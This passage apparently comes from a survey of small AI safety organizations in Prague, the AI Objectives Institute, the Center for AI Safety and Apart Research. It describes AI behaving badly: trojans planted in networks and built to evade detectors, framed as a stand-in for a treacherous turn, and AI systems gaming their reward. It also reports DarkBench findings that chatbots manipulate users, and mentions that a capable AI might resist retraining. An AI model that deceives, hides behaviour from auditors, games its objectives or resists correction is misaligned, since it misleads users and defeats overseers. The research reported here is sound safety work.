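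Many of the models also tended to pick an item because of its position. Showing both orders prevents this habit from creating a false preference, but the habit can still hide a real one. For example, if a model takes the first item in 80% of trials regardless of content and picks the AI version in 90% of the rest, it will pick the AI version in only 58% of all trials, because each version comes first half the time.

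After a published letter questioned the study, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Reply to Yu et al* that larger and more varied groups of people should repeat the human test. They defended the human texts as a fair comparison because online sellers often hire professional writers and academics work hard on their abstracts. They also accepted that the models might be reacting to a style rather than to the writer's identity, though people who do not write in that style would lose out either way.

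In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Żatuchin, who works at a university in Tallinn and a company called Rankfor.AI, rebuilt the results from the team's public data and confirmed the main finding. Żatuchin then tested whether each model especially favored its own writing. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and the data would very probably have revealed an advantage of five points. The models seem to share a taste for AI-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.

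If the models favor the same kind of writing, a person can gain much of the advantage by having any good model rewrite an advertisement. Laurito and colleagues warned that people who cannot or will not pay for AI writing help will be at a disadvantage. That warning fits the evidence better than their more dramatic scenario, in which companies keep their best models to themselves and AI agents increasingly trade with one another, leaving people out. All five models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

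### A university group with outside money

The founders combined a university group with a separate nonprofit. They wanted easy access to Charles University's experts and expected academic critics to keep their standards high. Students could write a master's or doctoral thesis with the group, and joining it would be less risky for young researchers' academic careers than working independently. The nonprofit gave the group more flexibility and let it pay competitive salaries.

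The *AI–AI bias* study shows the advantages and disadvantages of working at a university. It appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading journal, where critics could respond to it and outsiders could check its data, which nobody could do with Aligned AI's proprietary algorithm. But the journal article came out a year after the first version, when the models it tested were a year older. A university post also gave Kulveit time to pursue a theory that no customer would have paid for, but it did not give him enough staff. He told Filan that the group had far more interesting questions than capacity and was "slightly overstretched".

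The group described itself as fully funded when it began, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. It is unclear how much it has received since. Kulveit has acknowledged that the group's work is hard for funders to understand because its ideas are so different from those in the rest of AI safety. That is a risk for any group that depends on a few funders.

Prague also regularly hosts a four-day summer school for newcomers to alignment. It teaches doctoral students and machine-learning researchers the main approaches, and Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School* lists it at the Center for Theoretical Study. Longterm Wiki's *Organizing the fifth Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS)* records a Long-Term Future Fund grant to Epistea, a Czech association, for the 2025 school, with places for 120 people. The sixth took place in July 2026, and *Apply now to Human-Aligned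 AI Summer School 2026* (2026) lists the alignment of complex systems among its topics.

The group has stayed small. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists six contributors, with Kulveit as coordinator. At least one of them, Nora Ammann, has also worked at the British research agency ARIA. The wider field is small too. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people work full-time on this and related approaches, including those at the AI Objectives Institute.

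## The AI Objectives Institute: changing what AI and markets aim at

The AI Objectives Institute is an American nonprofit that studies the goals of AI systems together with those of the institutions that use them. Peter Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist, co-founded it in 2021. He thought markets and bureaucracies were already powerful and had flawed goals, and that AI would help them pursue those goals more effectively. He therefore wanted to work on the objectives of the economy and of AI at the same time. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Deger Turan, a later president of the institute, helped write, raises much of the same concern.

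Eckersley had spent twelve years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, where he helped start Let's Encrypt. The service gives websites free certificates for encrypting their traffic and, according to EFF, had issued more than a billion by the time he died. The Internet Hall of Fame records that he then directed research at the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and civil-society groups, from 2018 to 2020. In *About Peter Eckersley*, he also lists SafeLife, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent damages things its reward does not count. He later criticized markets for a similar problem.

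### Markets as optimizers

Developers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, a formula that scores its results, and the system may ignore or damage whatever the formula omits. In an online reply to a critic, Eckersley wrote that markets produce some bad outcomes for the same reason: the objective they optimize omits something people care about. He wanted an algorithmic approach to deciding whether and how to add the missing incentives, and did not want to dismantle markets.

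Suppose a paint factory can dump its waste in a river or treat it. If it dumps, it makes a profit of $100,000 a month but does $150,000 of damage to fishing businesses downstream. Treatment prevents the damage but costs $60,000, which cuts the profit to $40,000. The factory earns more by dumping, although the factory and the fishers together lose $50,000 that way and would gain $40,000 from treatment. A $150,000 tax on dumping makes the factory pay for the damage. It would then lose $50,000 by dumping, so it treats its waste.

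But if inspectors sample the river only in the morning, the factory can dump at night, avoid the tax and keep its $100,000. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Eckersley admitted that the institute had at first said too little about this problem. He thought taxes, subsidies, regulations and product labels had a significant chance of backfiring, and that these failures closely resembled AI safety failures. Armstrong's AI that writes "happy" across a frowning face similarly satisfies its designers' measure without doing what they intended.

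| | Machine-learning system | Market |
|---|---|---|
| What it optimizes | A score that developers choose | Profit, which depends on what people can and will pay for |
| What it leaves out | Anything the score does not count | Costs that fall on outsiders, and the needs of people without money |
| How people correct it | They change the score or the training examples and train again | They change taxes, laws or their own buying and investing |
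| How a correction fails | The system finds another unwanted way to score highly | Companies find loopholes, or the new rule does harm of its own |

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarized the institute's founding announcement in *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, an issue of his alignment newsletter. He wrote that researchers could use the comparison between AI and capitalism to look for proposed AI problems that already occur under capitalism, to improve capitalism with ideas from AI safety, and to apply lessons from capitalism to building aligned AI.

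### Where the comparison breaks down

One reader told Eckersley that a market has no place in its "source code" where anyone can set an objective, because it is a group of people who trade voluntarily, each for their own reasons. The reader blamed bad outcomes on how those people's interests interact, as in the delivery companies' Prisoner's Dilemma.

For the paint factory, the objection makes little practical difference, since either description leads to a tax on pollution. Economists have recommended such taxes for about a century. The same reader therefore asked how the institute's approach compared with the large economic literature on market and regulatory failure. This question was harder for Eckersley, because new terms for known problems would not help anyone solve them.

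The objection matters more when the problem is not a single missing cost. Several AI companies in a race may all want to slow down, but none will do so alone. Changing one company's goal would mostly let its rivals take the lead. The companies need a way to make credible commitments to one another, a solution that does not follow from picturing one optimizer with one faulty objective.

Another commenter doubted that alignment researchers could learn much from capitalism. Anyone who reforms an economy has to treat people as black boxes, whereas AI developers can inspect the numbers inside a model and run copies of it in identical situations to check whether it uses a concept consistently. Researchers who borrowed only the methods that work on economies would give up these advantages. The commenter found it more plausible that ideas from alignment could improve capitalism.

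Market participants can also resist correction, as the factory's owners could by lobbying against the tax. An ordinary AI model cannot stop its developers from retraining it, though a much more capable one might try. The comparison is therefore a better fit for the systems that alignment researchers fear than for those that existed when Eckersley proposed it.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the institute on political grounds. He had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in a round that supported the institute, and he describes that round in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He believed the institute wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda, and he thought this would be harmful whatever the agenda was.

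Eckersley replied that the group was trying not to take sides on which goals society should pursue. He thought people on the left and right disagree about the economy partly because they assume different things about how often markets fail and how often government intervention does harm. The institute hoped to reduce both kinds of failure. But deciding what is missing from an economy's objective requires some view of what the economy is for. Most people would agree that a factory should pay for the fish it kills, but they disagree about whether inequality counts as a failure. Eckersley acknowledged that the institute might take positions on how a society should choose its economic goals.

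### The founder's death and the 2023 research program

Eckersley died in September 2022, aged 43, shortly after a diagnosis of colon cancer, when the institute was little more than a year old. Turan, an AI entrepreneur, agreed to lead it after Eckersley's death, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. He had founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion. Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* calls him the AI Objectives Institute's first president and chief executive, and credits him with raising its money and building its team.

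In February 2023 the AI Objectives Institute published a white paper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. It also explained its strategy in an online post about "differential technological development", which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The institute liked this strategy because it can make progress without accurate forecasts or direct opposition to commercial incentives.

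The institute did not plan to do technical alignment or interpretability research, except where it concerned how AI fits into society. It called such research essential, but thought that someone also had to prepare institutions to use the results. It also ruled out work on making models more capable. This division of labor was reasonable for a small group, but it left the institute dependent on other researchers to solve what many of them considered the hardest problem.

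The program had three parts.

- Sociotechnical alignment covered ways to build AI systems and institutions that people can govern. Its main project was a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by the researcher known as Davidad. An institution would divide a task among limited, verified components, some of them people and some AI systems, with human oversight wherever the components connect. The institute hoped to show that this could match a single large model in restricted tests.
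- Scalable coordination covered ways to help large groups deliberate and cooperate, including the tool Talk to the City.
- Human autonomy covered ways to keep people able to judge and act for themselves, including experiments with existing AI.

The institute also planned to describe the use of AI as a repeated game. In each round, civilization uses some of its technical abilities, and this either strengthens or weakens its capacity to use later ones responsibly. For example, if people can trust that AI systems usually tell the truth, they will still be able to tell true information from false in the next round. Another project, Markets as Learning Optimizers, compared optimization in AI with optimization in social systems and was the closest to Eckersley's original argument.

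The institute expected socially useful projects to influence how people later developed and used much more powerful AI, though it conceded that the connection could be complex and unexpected. This gave it a weak basis for choosing projects, since almost any good use of AI could qualify.

### Talk to the City: from written opinions to a map

Talk to the City, a free, open-source tool, was the institute's attempt to find out what large numbers of people want. If a city asks 5,000 residents what to do about its libraries, officials can easily count votes for a few fixed options, but they would struggle to read 5,000 paragraphs. The tool uses language models to sort the answers. AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* outlines the process, and Nishio's *Talk to the City*, a set of notes by someone who used the tool in Japan, names the clustering methods.

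1. The organizers load the texts. These can be survey answers, blog posts, interview transcripts, or statements from Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's opinions.
2. A language model extracts the main arguments from each text. A parent who writes that the library closes before work ends, and that the children have nowhere quiet to read, has made two arguments.
3. The software represents the meaning of each argument as a list of numbers, so that similar arguments have similar numbers. It then simplifies these lists with a method called UMAP and finds dense groups with another called HDBSCAN.
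4. The tool writes a summary of the results and draws a map of the groups.
5. A reader explores the map and opens a group to see the smaller groups of arguments inside it.

In 2023 Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consulted the Taiwanese public about generative AI. The institute published a report on the responses in English and Mandarin. A report for a separate project, Recursive Public, covered priorities for the use of AI and let readers filter arguments by how widely participants agreed with them. In May 2024 Nishio and colleagues applied the tool to public comments on AI and copyright that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected. The institute has also worked with the Mina Foundation and activist groups in the United States, according to its entry in the PL Network directory.

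The institute had first planned to give each group of opinions its own chatbot, so that a reader could talk to a simulated citizens' assembly. Turan raised a problem with such chatbots at a meeting in late 2023, recorded in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*. Hou, who was organizing workshops on AI, asked for a chatbot that would answer questions based on her interviews. Turan thought a simple version was possible, but warned that the written reports would be much better than a bot speaking for people. He wanted a disclaimer, because people would object that they would never say such things.

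Tang thought some of this distortion could be useful, because a paraphrase that the speaker barely accepts may help an opposing group understand the idea. This may be true in mediation, but such a paraphrase is dangerous in a consultation, where officials need to know what people actually said. A report should let them check the original words. The institute planned to do this for interviews with activists in Michigan by linking the report to the source videos.

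Hou had also found a report in Chinese, but nobody at the meeting could tell her which data it came from, partly because there were too many versions. Even a report with clear origins represents only the people who took part. A large group on the map may reflect an organized campaign, so its size is not an estimate of public opinion.

A speaker for the institute acknowledged in a conversation archived by SayIt that the tool could summarize a discussion but did not yet return the summary to the participants to help the discussion develop. It is unclear whether any of the reports changed a government's decision.

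### What survived of the founder's plan

The institute kept Eckersley's stated mission, though its work became narrower. Its fundraising page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, still describes AI, markets and bureaucracies as large systems that should serve human interests. Eckersley had described the institute's subject as AI and "transformations of capitalism", but its best-documented product helps organizations consult people.

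Correcting an economy's goals requires learning what people want, but a clear map of opinions gives a company no reason to act on them. Let's Encrypt had shown that a free tool could change an industry, but it removed a cost for website owners. Talk to the City offered no such saving to a factory that profits from dumping waste. The Civic Tech Field Guide (2023) also lists the AI Supply Chain Observatory, a project to detect supply disruptions early, which dealt with the economy more directly but not with what it rewards. None of the institute's known projects changed a market's incentives.

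Some of its funding was specifically for the newer work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records a recommended grant of $500,000 for Talk to the City and another project, Moral Mirror. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, Jaan Tallinn gave $492,000 for general support in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2023. The two grants total $992,000, more than Aligned AI reported raising from investors that year.

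The Goodly Institute, another charity, received Tallinn's money on behalf of the AI Objectives Institute, an arrangement that resembles fiscal sponsorship. The AI Objectives Institute has had its own charitable status since 2024, according to its fundraising page.

Turan became chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*. Consistently Candid's *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting* introduces him as head of Metaculus and president of the institute, so he seems to have kept a role there. Colleen McKenzie has served as the institute's executive director, though it is unclear when she started.

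MATS's *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)* also lists him as president, although his biography on the same page describes that as a past job. The page offers research fellows help from the institute and includes gradual disempowerment among its topics, so it probably dates from 2025 or later. It is unclear whether the institute still had staff or active projects in late 2026.

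## The Center for AI Safety's first year: winning over machine-learning researchers

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wanted thousands more people to do technical safety research, which the AI Objectives Institute had left to others. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the center in spring 2022 because most machine-learning researchers ignored the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Researchers respond to open problems, benchmarks, prizes and access to computers, so the center offered these rather than relying mainly on argument.

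Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. He had led the work on MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks on which AI had progressed faster than Steinhardt's forecasters expected. Many developers used them to compare new language models, so he had already seen that a good test can attract a field's attention.

### Interesting problems instead of philosophy

Hendrycks had set out the approach before the center existed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed problems that researchers could start on at once and sorted them into four areas. Its four authors worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI.

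- Robustness means coping with rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, should ignore a stop sign printed on someone's shirt.
- Monitoring means detecting misuse, hidden flaws and abilities that a model's developers did not expect.
- Alignment includes the problem of systems that satisfy their stated goals in unwanted ways. In one boat-racing game, an AI got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
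- Systemic safety means using machine learning to protect the world around AI systems, for example by repairing insecure code.

A researcher could work on any of these without believing that AI might end humanity. Hendrycks said in a comment on the paper that this was deliberate. The team avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because research only about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics. Instead, it hinted at the risk of extinction or wrote "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and planned to attract them with interesting problems and prestige. He also told alignment researchers to stop sneering at people who worked on present-day problems, and to welcome experts who had no interest in effective altruism.

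Hendrycks thought a large community was necessary because safety would come from many small improvements, more than a few dedicated people could produce. More researchers could also make safety methods cheaper, so companies would be more likely to use them. He and his co-authors did not trust companies to use them unprompted, and gave the example of Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that regulators could set stricter standards if researchers had already worked out how to meet them.

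Researchers who come for an interesting problem may solve the version that is easiest to publish and never reach the one that matters for preventing catastrophes. They may also make AI more capable while calling their work safety research. To address this second risk, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who worked at the center, favored problems where progress brings little gain in general ability in their 2022 essay series "Pragmatic AI Safety". For example, they preferred research on honesty, which means a model says only what it believes, to research on truthfulness. A truthful model also has to be right, and a model that is right more often is more capable.

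The center later found that this rule is hard to apply to benchmarks. Its review of 2024 described research showing that scores on most language-model benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, correlate closely with general ability (Center for AI Safety, 2024), so a developer can improve many "safety" scores just by building a stronger model.

### Hidden triggers as a stand-in for deception

The center's best-known early contest dealt with trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a neural network. For example, an attacker who tampered with the training of a building's face-recognition system could make it open the door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. The system would work normally for everyone else, so ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw. The attacker may not need access to the developer's computers, because a few altered pictures posted online can end up in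 the training data.

Hendrycks and Woodside cared about trojans because of a different danger, the treacherous turn, in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while people can still correct it and acts on those goals once they cannot. Researchers in 2022 knew of no AI that was doing this, so they could not check whether a detector would catch one.

Trojans gave them something similar to practice on, because a trojan also lies dormant in nearly all situations and then suddenly changes the network's behavior. Larsen and Lifland gave the example of 300 altered items among 3 million training examples. Above all, researchers can plant trojans themselves, so they know which networks contain one and can score a detector exactly. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors had already called for a contest in which researchers would act as both attackers and auditors.

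Hendrycks and Woodside listed several limits to the resemblance. Most trojans of the time only made a classifier give the wrong label, while a treacherous AI might carry out a long plan. Its hidden behavior might also take a very different form inside the network from anything a person would plant, or it might be much easier to find, if people could read the AI's intentions in its reasoning.

### What the contestants achieved

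The contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, had a $50,000 prize pool. On its website, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the organizers asked how hard it is to find hidden behavior "that is trying to stay hidden". *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that they trained 8,000 neural networks for the contest, all of which classified images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. The trigger for the hidden behavior was either a small patch on the image or a pattern blended into the whole image. To make the trojans hard to find, the organizers started with clean networks and kept the altered ones as similar to the originals as they could.

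Contestants in the main task received networks labeled "trojan" or "clean", used them to train a detector, and ran it on unlabeled networks. The score was the chance that the detector would rate a random network with a trojan as more likely to contain one than a random clean network. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Other contestants tried to work out what a known trojan did, or built trojans to fool three existing detectors. In the final round, the detection teams had to detect trojans made with one of the most successful attack methods.

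| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | Detection score | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Predict the label a trojan produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap with its true position | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Build trojans that escape detection | Best score of three existing detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round: detect the evasive trojans | Detection score | 60.3% | 100% |

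The attackers' evasive trojans reduced the existing detectors to guesswork, but two teams then detected these trojans perfectly. This is encouraging for defenders, though the attackers had designed their trojans against three detectors they knew about and had no chance to respond to the new ones. The teams were also much better at telling whether a network had a trojan than at finding what triggered it.

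Larsen had worried that contestants would use whatever methods would win the contest, even ones that would not work on an AI as capable as a person. The results do not resolve that worry. Contestants in the main task could train on 1,000 networks made in the same way as the test networks, half of them with trojans. Someone auditing a deceptive AI would not have a labeled collection of other deceptive AIs to learn from. A detector might also score well by recognizing traces of how the organizers altered the networks, which an AI that became deceptive on its own would not have.

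Hendrycks and Woodside had conceded before the contest that trojan research might not apply to real treacherous turns, and that even making the task harder might not solve the problem. They still thought it was important to start early. Trojans gave researchers a standard problem they could work on step by step, with benchmarks for comparing results. Few people yet associated the subject with AI safety, so there was a chance to steer it toward work on catastrophic risks, and safety researchers could build academic careers in it.

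That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the work worthless, but not to Larsen, whose objection was about what a prize rewards. The organizers could have met that objection by testing detectors on kinds of trojans and networks that the contestants had never seen. The final round took a small step toward this by using a rival team's method, but only in small networks that read handwritten digits. The 2023 contest moved closer to the systems that worried people by adding a task in which teams searched for inputs that make large language models misbehave. The Center for AI Safety (2023) counted more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions in the contest.

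### Students, philosophers and computing power

The center also trained newcomers. In May 2022, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* announced a paid, remote summer course for undergraduates. Students began with machine learning and deep learning, spent about two weeks on safety, and could finish with a project of their own. Woodside, who managed the course, reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Many had assumed that the advertised workload of 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Eight of those who left had plagiarized, and at least two of the eight seemed to have enrolled only for the money. Woodside still thought the payments were worthwhile, because most graduates said they would not have taken part without them.

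Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the course had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one said it had made them see it as less important. The dropouts did not answer this survey. More importantly, 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two-thirds had read a book on the subject. The course may have been good training, but its results are little evidence of whether the center could win over researchers who had ignored the subject.

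The philosophy fellowship took the same approach to another discipline. About a dozen academic philosophers spent seven months of 2023 on questions such as whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could have moral status. They wrote 21 papers and started two books. They also organized three workshops at philosophy conferences and a special journal issue that received more than 30 papers. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records a grant of $1.433 million in February 2023 for the fellowship, the contest prizes and a workshop.

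That month the center also opened a computing cluster that safety researchers could use for free. Experiments on large language models need hardware that many university groups cannot afford. By November 2023 about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers. One of these found that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. In a survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped up their work considerably.

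The cluster suited the founders' strategy better than the course did. Researchers could use it without accepting any argument about extinction, and it let them run experiments that would otherwise have been too expensive. By the end of 2024 it had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers. Some of those researchers would have worked on safety anyway, and people who receive free computing have a reason to praise it.

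### FTX and Open Philanthropy

FTX supplied almost all of the center's income in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the bankrupt exchange said in a court filing that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, lists the center's income for that year as $6.66 million, its spending as $0.82 million and its staff as five. The center therefore still had most of the money when FTX collapsed that November, but FTX's creditors might want it back.

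Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the center in the same month. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* gives the amount and lists the three grants that followed.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5.16 million | General support |
| February 2023 | $1.43 million | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and contest prizes |
| April 2023 | $4.03 million | General support |
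| October 2023 | $1.87 million | "Exit grant" |

The four grants total about $12.5 million. The first could not have been part of the center's reported income for 2022, because nearly all of that income came from FTX. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which also draws on tax filings, lists $9,185,729 for 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. That is exactly the sum of the two grants for general support.

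Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* says that this last grant would cover about a year of operations, but doesn't explain why the support ended. On 25 October 2023, FTX's new managers asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena the center's records of payments from FTX and its contracts with the company. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* says that the payments were made between May and September 2022 and that, according to the managers, the center had rejected their earlier requests. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy's decision was related to the case.

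It is unclear whether the court issued the subpoena or the center returned any money. *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, a post on the EA Forum, explains that FTX had until November 2024 to sue the recipients of its donations. After that, a recipient was probably safe unless FTX had already filed a claim or the two sides had agreed to extend the deadline.

### The statement on extinction and the move into politics

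In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than two years earlier, Hendrycks had avoided using the word "extinction" with machine-learning researchers so as not to put them off.

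Within days of the statement, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and reporters asked the White House press secretary about it. That September the president of the European Commission quoted the whole statement in her annual address. The center later advised the British government on the science for its AI Safety Summit and set up a separate organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which could lobby for laws more freely than a charity. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* shows that the fund started with two employees and an income of $718,870 in 2023.

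In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The fund also campaigned for $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and Congress provided the money. By the end of the year the center's newsletter had more than 24,000 subscribers, about three times as many as a year earlier.

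The center's technical work also reached a wider audience through Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many academic subjects that it made with the company Scale AI. It began collecting questions in 2024, and more than 1,200 people contributed. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for a model that could use tools. The center and Scale AI have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions. The exam is one of the best-known tests of AI, but it measures what models can do, not whether they are safe.

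By 2025, the Center for AI Safety had more public influence than any other small alignment organization founded in 2021 or 2022. Its size by then is less clear, because the available staff and income figures end before 2025.

### What could explain the growth

Money is part of the explanation. FTX and Open Philanthropy together gave the center about $19 million in a year and a half, while Aligned AI reported raising $730,000 from investors in 2023, too little to run a computing cluster for 200 people. But the Cooperative AI Foundation was promised $15 million from the start and grew much more slowly, partly because it depended on other researchers to send it good proposals. The Center for AI Safety also ran its own courses and contests and wrote its own papers, so it could produce visible results sooner.

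The center also soon stopped depending on Open Philanthropy. It published research, ran courses and lobbied throughout 2024, although the exit grant would have covered much of that year. Grantable lists other donors, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which many individuals give ($2.5 million over 2023 and 2024), and OpenAI's nonprofit ($333,333 in 2024). Schmidt Sciences supported a $250,000 contest for new safety benchmarks.

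Timing also helped. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2023 millions of people had used it and governments were looking for advice about AI. The same statement might have attracted little notice a year earlier. Hendrycks's reputation may have helped too, since a less established researcher might have had more trouble recruiting contestants or signatories.

The founders would say that practical help and interesting problems brought researchers in. The evidence for this is mixed. About 300 people came to each of the safety socials that the center helped organize at two large AI conferences in 2023, a respectable number but far from a third of the field. The center became famous for an open warning about extinction, the kind of message that Hendrycks had originally avoided. Its technical work may have earned the signers' trust, or they may have become worried for other reasons,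 such as the abilities of the newest models, and been willing to sign a similar statement from any credible group.

The contests, the money, ChatGPT and the statement all came within about a year, so their effects are hard to separate. The center could learn more by asking its contestants and cluster users what they worked on before and what they work on now. In its published surveys, the center mostly asked whether people had found its help useful.

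## Apart Research: finding new researchers through weekend hackathons

Apart Research is a nonprofit that looks for future AI safety researchers by holding weekend hackathons, which it also calls sprints. Small teams, many of them online, spend about 48 hours on a research question and hand in a report. Esben Kran, a data scientist who had done research on brain-computer interfaces, founded Apart in 2022. He wanted to reach capable people anywhere in the world who might otherwise never come across the field.

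Many training programs require people to move to a city such as London or Berkeley, or to leave a job for several months. A weekend hackathon is easier to join for people who live far away or need their salary. Participants also produce a piece of research, which Kran thought was a better guide to ability than their degrees. Apart Research describes a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". Most people leave after the weekend, and the small staff concentrates on those who did the best work.

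A 48-hour hackathon favors researchers who can build and test something quickly over those who need a month to see that a question is badly posed. The format therefore suits experiments on language models better than the slow theoretical work of Kulveit's group in Prague.

### The Alignment Jams

The first hackathon began on 30 September 2022. Participants studied language models as "black boxes", looking only at the models' answers. Kran (2022) reports in *Results from the language model hackathon* that 15 people submitted seven projects and shared $2,000 in prizes. One team gave a model false statements such as "Eggs are vegan", wrapped in friendly remarks. The model was more truthful when the team told it only to be truthful than when they told it to be agreeable as well.

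Kran continued the events under the name Alignment Jam. By mid-2023 he had held 13, with more than 900 participants and 168 projects, according to Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager to organize and execute international AI safety hackathons*. One of the best-known results was Joseph Miller and Clement Neo's discovery of a neuron in GPT-2 that helps it produce the word "an". *Alignment Jam* (Kran, 2023) lists it among the posts from these weekends. Neo later worked for Apart.

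Local groups ran many of the events. Renan Araujo held one on AI governance for about 30 people through Condor Camp, a program for Brazilian university students. Apart supplied good questions, speakers and mentors, which Araujo's group could not have provided by itself. One participant, who had stopped working on AI governance, led a team that weekend and used the project to get into a research fellowship. Araujo gave Apart $5,000 but was less sure of the quality of the research, and wondered whether Apart put too much weight on publishing it.

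Other organizations used the hackathons to produce research. The Cooperative AI Foundation held one with Apart on failures among multiple agents. It drew more than 150 sign-ups and produced 21 projects. Two of the projects became workshop papers, and two contributed to the foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

### From a weekend to a published paper

Alex Foote, a data scientist with a master's degree, entered the November 2022 hackathon on interpretability. Apart then helped Foote develop the project into a tool for examining what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Foote was lead author of a paper on the tool, which appeared in a workshop at ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference. The workshops are less selective than the main program.

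A participant who started today would go through an extra stage.

1. In the sprint, the team chooses a question, runs its experiments and submits a report. Outside judges score it and write comments.
2. The best teams enter the Studio, which Apart added in late 2024. They spend four to six weeks turning the weekend's idea into a research proposal.
3. The strongest proposals go on to the fellowship, which lasts four to six months. Fellows work remotely and part-time, with a mentor, a project manager and computing power.
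4. The team submits a paper to a conference or workshop, whose reviewers provide a check from outside Apart.

The first selection is hard to do well. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging at a September 2026 sprint with 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Apart expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report and to give separate scores from 1 to 5 for potential impact, soundness and clarity of writing. A 3 means solid work for a weekend, and Apart expects at most 5–10% of projects to earn a 5 on any one score.

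Schipper gave no fives and thought two of the eight reports were sound. The average clarity score Schipper gave rose from 2.50 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four. The later reports may have been clearer, but when Schipper reread the first four, two of the scores seemed too harsh. Most judges probably don't check their scores this way, so some good teams must miss the Studio by bad luck.

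### DarkBench: testing chatbots for manipulation

Apart's most successful paper, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), also began in its sprints. *DarkBench* tested whether chatbots do things similar to dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions, usually for profit. An example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel.

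The team defined six patterns and wrote prompts by hand that were likely to draw out each one. A language model produced more prompts in the same style, which the team reviewed, for a total of 660. The team gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, which produced 9,240 conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o all judged whether each conversation contained the pattern, and human experts checked samples of their judgments.

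| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A summary or rewording that changes the user's meaning | 79% | GPT-4o 52%, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro 94% |
| User retention | False friendship that keeps the user talking | 77% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41%, Llama 3 70B 97% |
| Harmful generation | Harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% | Claude 3 Opus 15%, Mistral 7B 86% |
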